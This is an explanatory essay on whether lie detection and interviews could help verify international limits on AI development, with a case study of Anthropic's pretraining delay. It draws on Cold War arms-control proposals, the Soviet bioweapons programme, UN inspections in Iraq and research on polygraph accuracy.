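# Lie detection and the verification of limits on AI development

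## What a verifier has to find out, and who or what could tell it

Lie detection is the attempt to judge from a person's words, behaviour, bodily reactions or brain activity whether that person is lying. Verification is checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. States have long needed verification for arms control, and in the past few years researchers have begun to ask how it could work for artificial intelligence. A development limit is an agreed rule on how AI may be built. A state or company could try to hide the activity that the limit governs, but some of its own people would have to know about it. The other parties can examine equipment and records, or question those people, with or without a lie test.

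Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recently set itself a limit of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was delaying the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the model's files and the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people intend), and he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

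A rival might not believe the announcement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) copied its key paragraph to the discussion forum LessWrong. Within hours, a reader there suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend its chips on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that after so public a statement, someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham.

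By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of that lead over China, so a competitor that slowed down in response to a false announcement would lose substantial ground. Anthropic does let some outsiders in. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for a study of how fast the company's models improve. But Anthropic invited these people, and a hostile government would probably want evidence that did not depend on whom the company chose to let in.

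### What it takes to train a model

A model like Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Pretraining creates the model from a huge body of data, fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour, and inference is using the finished model to do work.

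Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, name three inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute, the specialised chips that run the calculations. People supply or guide all three. Data and algorithms are files, and it is extremely difficult to show that nobody has kept a copy. Compute is much bulkier than files. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they say frontier development in early 2025 used on the order of hundreds of thousands.

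Developing leading AI models has also involved many people so far. The papers introducing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres.

The size of a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. For example, if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

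### Four kinds of limit

A cap on owned computing power restricts only the number of chips a developer owns. It is the simplest limit to check, since a verifier mostly has to find and count hardware, but it doesn't rule out any particular training run, because a developer with half the chips can do the same run in twice the time. It also misses anyone who rents chips, unless the cap covers rented chips as well.

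A threshold on training runs restricts the whole product, for instance by forbidding any run above 10²⁵ operations. To check compliance, the verifier must learn what the chips did, including whether a thousand small jobs were parts of one large one, so counting chips is no longer enough. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt) describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold gets looser every year.

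A pause forbids some activity altogether for a time, and what a verifier has to look for depends on the activity. Anthropic's delay covers the pretraining of one model, so a verifier looks for one big training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. A verifier of that pause would also have to look for ordinary research. Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants legislation that would slow it.

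The hardest limit to check is probably a ban on certain research, such as work on a particular training method or on AI systems that improve other AI systems, because an early experiment may need few chips and a handful of people. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale uses of compute largely outside their scheme, and Harack and colleagues think that governing algorithms would require controls on personnel. Verifying a research ban would therefore rely most heavily on testimony, even though very few people would know about the research.

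### Declared and undeclared activity

Baker and colleagues use "prover" for the party that must show its compliance and "verifier" for the party that checks it. The prover, which may be a company or a state, first declares in confidence which large computing clusters it has and what it uses them for. The verifier must then check that the declared activity is as described and within the rules, and that the prover has left nothing out.

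Each task splits in two. Suppose that an agreement had bound Anthropic to its delay, and that the company had declared that its clusters spent December serving customers and running small experiments. The verifier would need to ask:

- Did the clusters really do the work in the declaration?
- Does that work comply, or does one of the "experiments" amount to pretraining under another name?
- Did the same clusters also do something that the declaration omits?
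- Does Anthropic have the use of other clusters that it never declared?

If the answers are yes, it complies, no and no, then no large-scale violation took place. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, however, and will choose the one where detection is least likely. If a verifier would catch a false description nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten, its real chance of catching a careful violator is about three in ten. (A violator could also spread small violations over several checks, which complicates the sum.)

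None of the four questions addresses the LessWrong reader's suspicion. If Anthropic had no pretraining run due before January, every declaration could be accurate and the company would still have given up nothing by delaying. Verification can establish that a party kept to a limit, but whoever negotiates the limit has to judge whether it requires any sacrifice.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

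A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as a nuclear test proves that a state has the bomb, but no such demonstration can prove that it lacks a capability. Harack and colleagues give the example of a prover who may be able to provide a highly credible account of what a known research team does, but can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere. Two of the four questions about Anthropic also require proving a negative, as does verifying a pause as a whole.

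Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope. They base the process on declarations, which are finite in number and make definite claims; they search separately for omissions and inconsistencies; and they use inputs that exist in a known, limited quantity. If a state has acquired a million AI chips and the verifier can account for 960,000, then at most 40,000 are free for hidden work. Knowing that limit helps a great deal, but 40,000 chips are still plenty for a large-scale run as Baker and colleagues define it, and a secret chip factory would make the starting total wrong.

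There is no such total for people or ideas. If a hundred employees say they know of no hidden project, that is weak evidence that none exists unless some of them would have known of one. But if a single employee names a building, inspectors can look for a project there instead of trying to show that none exists anywhere.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six "layers", each of which could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions. The first three rely on hardware and the last three on people.

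1. Security features inside AI chips could make the chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, which are separate devices, could copy samples of the data that passes between chips, so that a verifier can compare them with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use, so that a verifier can check whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
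4. Whistleblower programmes could give employees a protected, and perhaps paid, way to report a violation deliberately.
5. Interviews could bring out a violation that an employee did not mean to reveal, for instance because two colleagues' stories conflict.
6. National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the prover's cooperation, through human sources, intercepted communications and hacking.

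The division is not perfectly clean, since a good deal of intelligence work involves no human source at all.

The hardware layers could give more precise answers, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research and engineering make substantial progress. These layers also face the transparency-security tradeoff, in which evidence that proves compliance may reveal secrets the prover needs to protect, such as model weights. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, states that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately and asks the US government to support an effort to build them.

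Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so states could start them sooner. Their effectiveness is much less clear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs (people who know of it and help to hide it), how loyal they are, and how well they can lie. These programmes and the hardware checks support each other, since a state that wants to defeat the checks may need people to tamper with chips or alter their design, and each of those people is another possible witness.

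Baker and colleagues write that one way to make interviews relatively robust would be lie-detection technology more reliable than any that now exists. They decline to recommend developing it because of the potential for abuse.

### What a lie test could add

Three numbers describe how a lie test performs on a group of people. Sensitivity is the share of liars the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people it flags. The base rate is the share of liars among everyone tested, so improving the test does not change it.

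Suppose that a verifier questions 200 engineers about a hidden training run, and that 10 of them (a base rate of 5%) know of it and deny it. The test flags 8 of these 10 (a sensitivity of 80%) and 19 of the 190 who are telling the truth (a false positive rate of 10%). These figures are invented and don't describe an actual test. The test misses two liars, and the verifier can't tell from the test alone which 8 of the 27 flagged engineers are lying.

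Even a lie test that made no errors would show only what a person believes, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose an engineer maintains a cluster that is being used for a secret training run, but her managers have told her that it serves customers. She will say that she knows of no secret training run, and she will correctly pass. An employee who believes a false rumour of a violation and reports it sincerely would also pass.

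It therefore matters a great deal whom the verifier can question. A perfect lie-detection test of Amodei would nearly settle whether Anthropic had delayed its pretraining, because as chief executive he would almost certainly know. But Harack and colleagues point out that in a high-stakes agreement the prover, such as a state with a secret programme, could keep interviewers away from anyone who has witnessed a violation, or staff the forbidden work only with people whose loyalty it trusts. The verifier might then test hundreds of honest employees without error and never meet anyone who knew about the violation.

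## Earlier attempts to verify arms limits by questioning people

*An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964) traces the idea of checking an arms agreement with lie detectors to a January 1956 memorandum by Lewis Bohn at RAND, an American research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) set out the general approach of supplementing site inspections by looking for violations "in people, not in places". A missile factory in Siberia is hard to find, but outsiders can already identify most of the ministers, generals and leading scientists who would have to know about it.

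### Who would answer questions, and about what

Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues (1982), in *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals*, summarise what Bohn had in mind. Guards, clerks, accountants, pilots and technicians who came across a violation would have a safe way to report it to an international organisation. They could earn a reward for doing so and face legal penalties for keeping quiet. To find out whether this worked, the organisation would now and then stage a fake violation and wait to see whether anyone reported it. (That would show whether people notice such things and bother to write in. It would be a weaker test of whether they would defy a government that was threatening them.)

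To avoid depending on volunteers alone, Bohn proposed that each country also list perhaps a thousand people to be questioned more closely while instruments such as a polygraph recorded their reactions. For a ban on nuclear tests, he suggested a shorter list of perhaps 100 top officials and scientists. An international committee would periodically ask them whether they had taken part in an illegal test or knew of one, but would not ask about legitimate military secrets. He wanted to use the polygraph for this questioning only if it was made reliable first.

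Ralph Gerard, of the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, wanted to test the leaders themselves. In *To prevent another world war*, Gerard (1961) proposed that anyone speaking officially for a country, in private negotiations or in public, should take a lie test run by technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations. He preferred to call it "truth detection", since a statesman could volunteer for it to convince the world that he was sincere. But Gerard's test would often be about intentions, whereas Bohn's questions were mostly about whether things had happened. A leader who intends to keep an agreement can later change his mind or lose office.

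Other versions of the idea varied widely in how far they went. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, suggested tax-free rewards of $100,000 or more for reporting a violation, with sanctuary abroad for the informant's family. He thought an agreement could exempt heads of state from questioning without losing much. The psychologist Elton McNeil listed hypnosis, LSD, brainwashing and electrodes in the brain among the techniques that might be used. He conceded that several might be too intrusive and proposed, as a practical minimum, training inspectors to observe people as clinical psychologists do.

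### Why so large a secret was supposed to leak

Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, argued in *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) that a secret missile force would be hard to conceal because building it would involve many people, and the defection of just one would expose the effort. He estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a rival of continental size. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million and an hour of labour about $5, so each missile took about 400,000 hours of work, or 200 people working for a year. The whole force would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years.

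He called his scheme "inspection by the people". The disarmament agreement would make it every citizen's duty to report violations, and the inspectors would have guaranteed time on radio and television to explain what to look for. People would send their reports by ordinary post. The inspectors would keep posting letters to themselves from all over the country to check that no government was intercepting the mail, and would treat any missing letter as a warning.

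The estimate of 40,000 person-years probably overstates the number of possible witnesses, because it includes the labour for raw materials and power. A steelworker would not know that the steel was for a missile. Melman pointed out that many American workers made parts without knowing what they were for, and that ideology or terror could keep a population quiet. He also asked three teams of volunteers to plan how they would evade inspection. One concluded that it was best to hide weapons before the inspections started, and Melman agreed. Some of the systems this team devised needed a crew of only six.

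Would people report their own country? William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, arranged for polling organisations to put three questions to people in six countries in March 1958. Melman gives the share who answered favourably:

| Country | Favour a world inspection body | Favour a duty to report violations | Would report one personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% |
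| France | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in four of the countries, but it rose in the United States. Some Americans who opposed the inspection body said they didn't trust the Russians, while those who would report a violation often said that citizens should obey the law. Even among 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that Evan chose for its patriotism, 59% said they would report a violation.

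These figures are weak evidence of what people would do. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, notes that the third question asked about "someone" secretly making forbidden weapons, and that respondents may not have realised that this could mean their own government. Telling an interviewer that you would report a crime also carries no risk. Melman thought that even half the stated numbers would be enough, which is fair if the people who knew about a violation were typical of the public. But a government breaking a treaty would try to limit that knowledge to people who were unlikely to report it.

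Evan had no data on the Soviet Union either, and Melman accepted that inspection there might have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors. This was a big concession, since the Soviet Union was the country Americans most wanted to check. But when a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1960 whether he would turn the whole population into an inspection force, he said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". Portnoy thought the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond was to propose the idea to them.

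The opposite worry was that people would report too much. Honest mistakes could set off one crisis after another, and a violator could bury true reports under false ones. Portnoy pointed to the European Commission on Human Rights as a precedent. It had received over 4,600 complaints since 1953 and had rejected about 95% without asking the accused government to comment. He suggested that a rival state could similarly check reports of arms violations against its own intelligence, and challenge the accused government only over the few that looked serious. The citizens' letters would then serve more as leads for intelligence agencies than as separate proof.

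### What the Pentagon knew about lie detection

Jesse Orlansky tried to find out whether the polygraph, which some of these proposals relied on, worked. He wrote his study in July 1962 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Defense Department, and a declassified version followed two years later. American military and security agencies had given almost 200,000 polygraph tests in the previous ten years. Orlansky made nine visits to five government organisations to ask how often the tests had been right. Some examiners told him that later checks had confirmed 95 to 97% of their judgments, but nobody showed him any records, and two of the organisations apparently kept none.

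Agencies used the polygraph in a way that made its errors hard to discover. If an examiner judged that a job applicant was lying, the agency normally turned the applicant away without investigating further, so it never learned whether the examiner was wrong. The best figures came from the Army's military police, whose examiners saw signs of deception in 1,302 tests. About half of these results led to an admission and another fifth were confirmed by other means, but the police could not substantiate 27.5% of them. An admission is also ambiguous evidence that the polygraph works, since a skilled interrogator may get one without it.

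Orlansky concluded that the validity of the method was "still not known". He shared the examiners' belief that it worked, but refused to count that belief as evidence. He recommended research on how accurate the test was, how to improve the interview and the sensors, and how people might beat it. He said the research should also cover the effects of culture and politics if the government wanted to use lie detection in arms control. Later experiments give a better idea of the test's accuracy.

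He was quite sympathetic to using "knowledge detection", as Bohn called it, for arms control itself. Soviet leaders would not accept inspectors all over their country, and he saw such questioning as a possible way round this. Inspectors could regularly question a random selection of key scientists, soldiers and politicians, and ask to visit a site only when the answers pointed to one. They could also ask about plans, which leave little physical trace.

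Orlansky also argued that looking for a violation in a group is easier than judging one suspect. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and inspectors give it to 20 officials. If there is no violation, the test will flag 2 of them on average. If all 20 know of a violation and deny it, the test will flag about 16, so even a fairly poor test separates those two cases clearly. But if only one of the 20 knows, the test will flag 2.7 on average, which the inspectors could hardly tell from 2.

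This calculation assumes that each official's result is independent of the others, but one objection Orlansky recorded suggests that it might not be. He asked whether leaders would show any signs of deception when they misled foreigners in what they saw as their country's interest. If they didn't, the test would miss most of them, and questioning more of them would not help. He also doubted that lie detection would work equally well across cultures, and noted that a government could keep its leaders ignorant of whatever it wanted them to deny. There was also no evidence that the Soviet Union would find questioning more acceptable than inspection.

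Congress was less sympathetic. In March 1965, a year after it printed Orlansky's study in its hearings, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that there was no such thing as a "lie detector". It returned to the subject in *The Use of Polygraphs and Similar Devices by Federal Agencies* (1976).

### What the nuclear treaties used instead

Governments never adopted the idea. Crawford and colleagues catalogue 296 verification proposals from governments, international bodies and academics, and classify only eight as psychological or "non-physical" inspection, all made by academics and other individual writers between 1961 and 1963. According to Portnoy, by 1971 politicians and academics had almost completely ignored inspection by the people since the first burst of interest.

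The nuclear treaties relied on counting and measuring things. According to a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection from 1946 to 1970, and the Soviet Union usually refused it. Satellites avoided this dispute because they could photograph missile sites without anyone's permission. The SALT agreements of 1972, which limited missiles and missile defences, left verification to "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the INF treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, inspectors visited bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear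 weapons are not diverting material to make them, measures the material, audits the records, and uses seals and cameras.

When the available evidence could not verify a limit, negotiators adjusted the limit. Satellite images showed how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Portnoy suggested in 1971 that citizens' reports could help fill this gap. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, used a simpler method. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several. This rule would miscount some missiles, but each side could verify it by watching the other's tests from outside the country.

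There seems to be no record of a government considering lie detection for a treaty and explaining why it said no, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The polygraph's unreliability surely mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because governments also ignored inspection by the people, which needed no polygraph. Critics told Portnoy's generation that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when to be disloyal, and this seems a better explanation. The timing was also bad, because an American spy satellite first returned film from orbit in August 1960, the same year as the RAND paper. After that, the superpowers could check the limits they cared about most without questioning people.

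Some arms treaties allow interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets inspectors question a facility's staff, but representatives of the government being inspected must be present.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Satellites are much less useful for detecting biological weapons, which a laboratory can make in buildings that look ordinary from above. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up a vast secret programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

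The first sign of trouble was an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and for years outside scientists could not settle the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that fitted his account, although their hosts continued to deny it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States and described it in more detail. That year a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson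 went to Sverdlovsk, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

This partly supports Melman, since a single well-placed defector exposed the programme. But it employed tens of thousands of people, about as many as Melman had thought impossible to keep quiet, and about fifteen years passed before one of its leading scientists told the West about it. Many of the staff did not know what their work was for, few could travel abroad, and Alibek later said he had believed the Americans were doing the same. A similar delay would make defectors useless for checking a pause in AI training that lasts weeks or months.

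### Iraq

Iraq is probably the fullest test so far of interviews as a way to verify arms limits. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body called UNSCOM ran the rest.

The first lead on Iraq's nuclear programme came from an Iraqi engineer who had defected and told American officials about secret equipment for enriching uranium. In June 1991 IAEA inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. UNSCOM discovered the biological programme mainly through records. It learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq's scientists and officials could not explain this, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam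 Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and it handed over a huge store of documents.

Inspectors rarely found things by chance. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM and resumed inspections in November 2002. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he said that UNSCOM "hardly ever stumbled upon something". His own inspectors found a store of documents because an intelligence agency had told them where to look. He never learned whether the government had hidden the papers or a scientist had taken his work home.

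By then the Security Council had given the inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them abroad. The Iraqi government refused to let its scientists leave, as *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported. Inside Iraq, interviewees asked for witnesses. At one point, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, UNMOVIC had requested private interviews with 13 people and held none, and the latest two had each insisted on having a witness. Reuters reported that by 18 February 2003 UNMOVIC had spoken to only three scientists alone and without a tape recorder. Some private interviews were substantial, including one with a senior scientist that lasted about four hours, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*.

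The IAEA met the same resistance, according to its account of the interviews, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes. Iraq had supplied a list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, and the agency interviewed 17 people at places it chose. At first they would not talk without an Iraqi observer. Then they agreed to come alone but wanted a recording, and in the end two accepted a private interview with no tape. The IAEA still found most of the interviews a significant help, probably because it already had years of records and site visits to compare the answers with.

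A scientist with nothing to hide also had good reason to demand a witness, who could confirm what he had told foreigners if his own government later accused him of betraying it. After the American-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not revived its nuclear programme. So most Iraqi scientists who denied that such weapons existed were telling the truth, but a well-coached liar would have given the same answer.

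Site inspections did not settle the matter either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites in under four months. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. No such programme existed, but the United States did not accept the report as proof.

American officials put more faith in an informant they had never questioned. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He was seeking asylum at the time, which was one of the rewards Bohn and Wiesner had wanted to offer informants. The United States presented his story to the Security Council as fact before UNMOVIC visited a site he had named and found no trace of the laboratories. In 2011 he admitted that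 he had made the story up.

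## How the polygraph works and how accurate it is

When Orlansky asked American agencies in the early 1960s how often their polygraph tests were right, none of them could show him. Researchers have since published some 200 studies of the question and still disagree about the answer. The most thorough review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which grew out of a dispute over testing staff at American nuclear weapons laboratories. (The council advises the US government on science.)

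### A test from start to finish

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse while a person answers questions. An examiner then compares the reactions to different questions to infer whether the person is lying. The most common questioning method is the comparison question test. Suppose a verifier suspects a company of training a model at an undeclared data centre in December, and tests an engineer who denies having worked there.

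The examiner starts with an interview in which she explains the procedure, goes through the questions so that the engineer understands them as she does, and tries to convince him that the machine will catch any lie. She may ask him to lie about something trivial, such as a number he has picked, and then show him his reaction. These demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee, according to the National Research Council.

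Next she attaches the sensors and asks a series of yes-or-no questions. The relevant questions are about the matter at issue, such as whether he worked on the December training run. The comparison questions are about common misdeeds, such as whether he has ever stolen a small object from work, and she chooses them so that almost anyone will lie or feel unsure about the answer. In another version, she tells him to lie when answering the comparison questions. There are usually two or three questions of each kind, and she goes through the series several times.

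To score the test, she compares each reaction to a relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question, and scores the difference from −3 to +3. A negative number means the relevant question produced the stronger reaction. Three relevant questions, three kinds of measurement and three rounds give 27 numbers, which she adds up. In one common system, a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive. The National Research Council points out that these cutoffs are policy choices, since a cutoff that catches more liars also flags more truthful people.

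Numerical scoring can look more objective than it is. According to *Believing Is Seeing* (2018), the evidence does not support the assumption that such systems protect scorers from their own expectations. An examiner from a rival state would probably have strong expectations.

If the chart suggests deception, the examiner tells the engineer that he seems to have a problem with a particular question and asks him why. He may have misunderstood the question, in which case she can explain it and run the test again. Otherwise she may press him for an admission, so a polygraph examination is partly an interrogation.

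### What the test assumes

The comparison question test assumes that liars react more strongly to the relevant questions and truthful people to the comparison questions. An engineer who never worked on a secret training run can deny it honestly, so in theory he should worry more about a comparison question, such as whether he has ever stolen office supplies.

But the body has no reaction that is unique to lying. A truthful engineer knows that the question about the training run could end his career or start an international crisis, and his fear of a false accusation may produce the reaction the examiner is looking for. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others already believe them guilty. Surprise can have a similar effect, because people also react to things that are new or significant to them. Going through the questions beforehand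 removes some surprise, but a question could still remind the engineer of an incident he had forgotten.

The test can also miss a liar who is calm about the relevant questions or unusually worried about the comparison questions. Orlansky doubted that lie detection would work equally well across cultures, and there is some reason for concern. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of the polygraph, wrote that Bedouin tribesmen were far less reactive than Israeli Jews. The test can still be of some use for them because it compares each person's reactions with one another, but smaller reactions probably give the examiner less to compare.

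### What the National Research Council found

The council's committee found 194 separate studies and set six minimum requirements. Among other things, a study had to include both liars and truthful people, establish independently who was lying, and have the charts scored by someone who didn't know who was lying. Only 57 studies met minimal scientific standards and gave usable figures for accuracy. Fifty of them were laboratory studies, with 3,099 examinations. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as taking money from an office, and then deny it, while others deny it truthfully. The remaining seven studies used records of real investigations.

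To compare studies with different cutoffs, the committee used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each cutoff for judging a chart deceptive gives one sensitivity and one false positive rate, and the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a test that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's.

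The National Research Council gives three examples of cutoffs for a test with an area of 0.8:

| Cutoff | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 12% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Suspicious | 88% | 50% |

The median area under the ROC curve was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced cutoff would classify about 78% of each group correctly at an area of 0.86 and about 81% at 0.89. Catching 80% of liars while flagging only 10% of truthful people would require an area of about 0.93, higher than either median.

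Results varied widely between studies. Among those with a false positive rate of roughly 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%, and the committee could explain little of the variation. Newer studies did not report better results than older ones.

The committee judged the evidence to be "scanty and scientifically weak". It concluded that the polygraph can detect lies about a specific incident "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", but that it is probably less accurate in practice than in the studies. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose. Higher stakes might frighten liars more and make them easier to catch, but they might also frighten truthful people. The committee found only one laboratory study in which the result could seriously affect people's lives, and it was too small to be useful. Medical tests also tend to do worse in general use than in early trials,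 where conditions are better and cases clearer. And the studies mostly tested people with no training in countermeasures, which are ways for an examinee to make the test give the wrong result.

Agencies that rely on the polygraph had also funded most of the research, which created a conflict of interest. The committee heard allegations that agencies had suppressed unwelcome results, but it did not investigate those allegations. It found that the polygraph accuracy reported in studies differed little by who had funded them.

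### Why a known crime is easier than an open search

These figures come from tests about one known event. Employers and security agencies more often use the polygraph for screening, asking general questions with no particular event in mind, such as whether someone has ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. The National Research Council gives three reasons why screening is different. General questions about past conduct resemble the comparison questions, so reactions to the two may be harder to tell apart. People may not know whether a question covers something they did. And the base rate of deception is usually very low in screening, whereas in the studies it was often about 50%.

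It is also hard to define a correct result in screening. At the US Department of Energy, 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested had reactions that called for further testing. All 85 then admitted to minor lapses, and the department cleared them. Some officials took these admissions as proof that the test was highly accurate. But the programme was meant to find serious security breaches, and by that standard all 85 were false positives unless someone was still hiding one. Almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule, so examiners might have got similar admissions from people who passed.

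An AI verifier would face both situations. If intelligence pointed to a particular data centre, the verifier could ask about work done there in December, much as the police ask about a known burglary. Without such a lead, it would have to ask something like "Have you taken part in any undeclared training run?" Most engineers would not know what their employer had declared, so an honest engineer might worry that a small experiment he had worked on had not been reported.

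The council found only one study of a real screening programme, and that study was flawed. The council concluded that accuracy in screening is "almost certainly lower" than in tests about a specific incident. A verifier would therefore have the least reason to trust a polygraph when using it to screen for undeclared activity.

### The trouble with confessions

Field studies test the polygraph on people who have something to lose, but researchers usually rely on confessions to establish who was lying. This can make the test look more accurate than it is, because a suspect who fails is more likely to face hard questioning and confess.

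In an example from the National Research Council, the police test 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67%. Later, 30% of those who failed and 10% of those who passed confess, which gives 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. A researcher who counts only these 70 confirmed cases leaves out the other 230 guilty suspects and reports a sensitivity of 86%, because 60 of the 70 failed.

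The psychologist William Iacono devised a more extreme example in 1991, in which the polygraph is no better than a coin toss. The police investigate 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and stop testing as soon as somebody fails. Only guilty suspects who fail confess, and 20% of them do.

- In 400 cases the police test the guilty suspect first. He fails in 200 of them and confesses in 40.
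- In the other 400 they test the innocent suspect first. He fails in 200, and the police look no further. In the 200 where he passes they test the guilty suspect, who fails in 100 and confesses in 20.

That makes 60 confessions. In every case the guilty suspect failed, and the innocent suspect passed whenever the police had tested him too. A study of these confirmed cases would find the coin toss 100% accurate.

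Charles Honts and Steven Thurber disputed this argument in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They object that police often test the remaining suspects after one has failed, and that guilty people who pass may confess later when other evidence turns up. They add that if confessions greatly inflated the results, field studies should report much higher accuracy than laboratory studies, where the researchers know who is lying. The council's medians for the two kinds of study were almost the same. This is a good reason to doubt that the polygraph's accuracy is close to chance, but it doesn't rule out some bias. True accuracy could be lower in the field than in the laboratory, with the bias raising the field results to a similar level.

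A more direct test is to look at guilty people whom investigators caught in other ways. *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) examined 3,349 US Army tests and found no significant difference between guilty suspects who had confessed and those who had not. This is fairly reassuring, but a failed test can also prompt investigators to look harder for physical evidence, and a guilty suspect who passed and was never caught would be in neither group.

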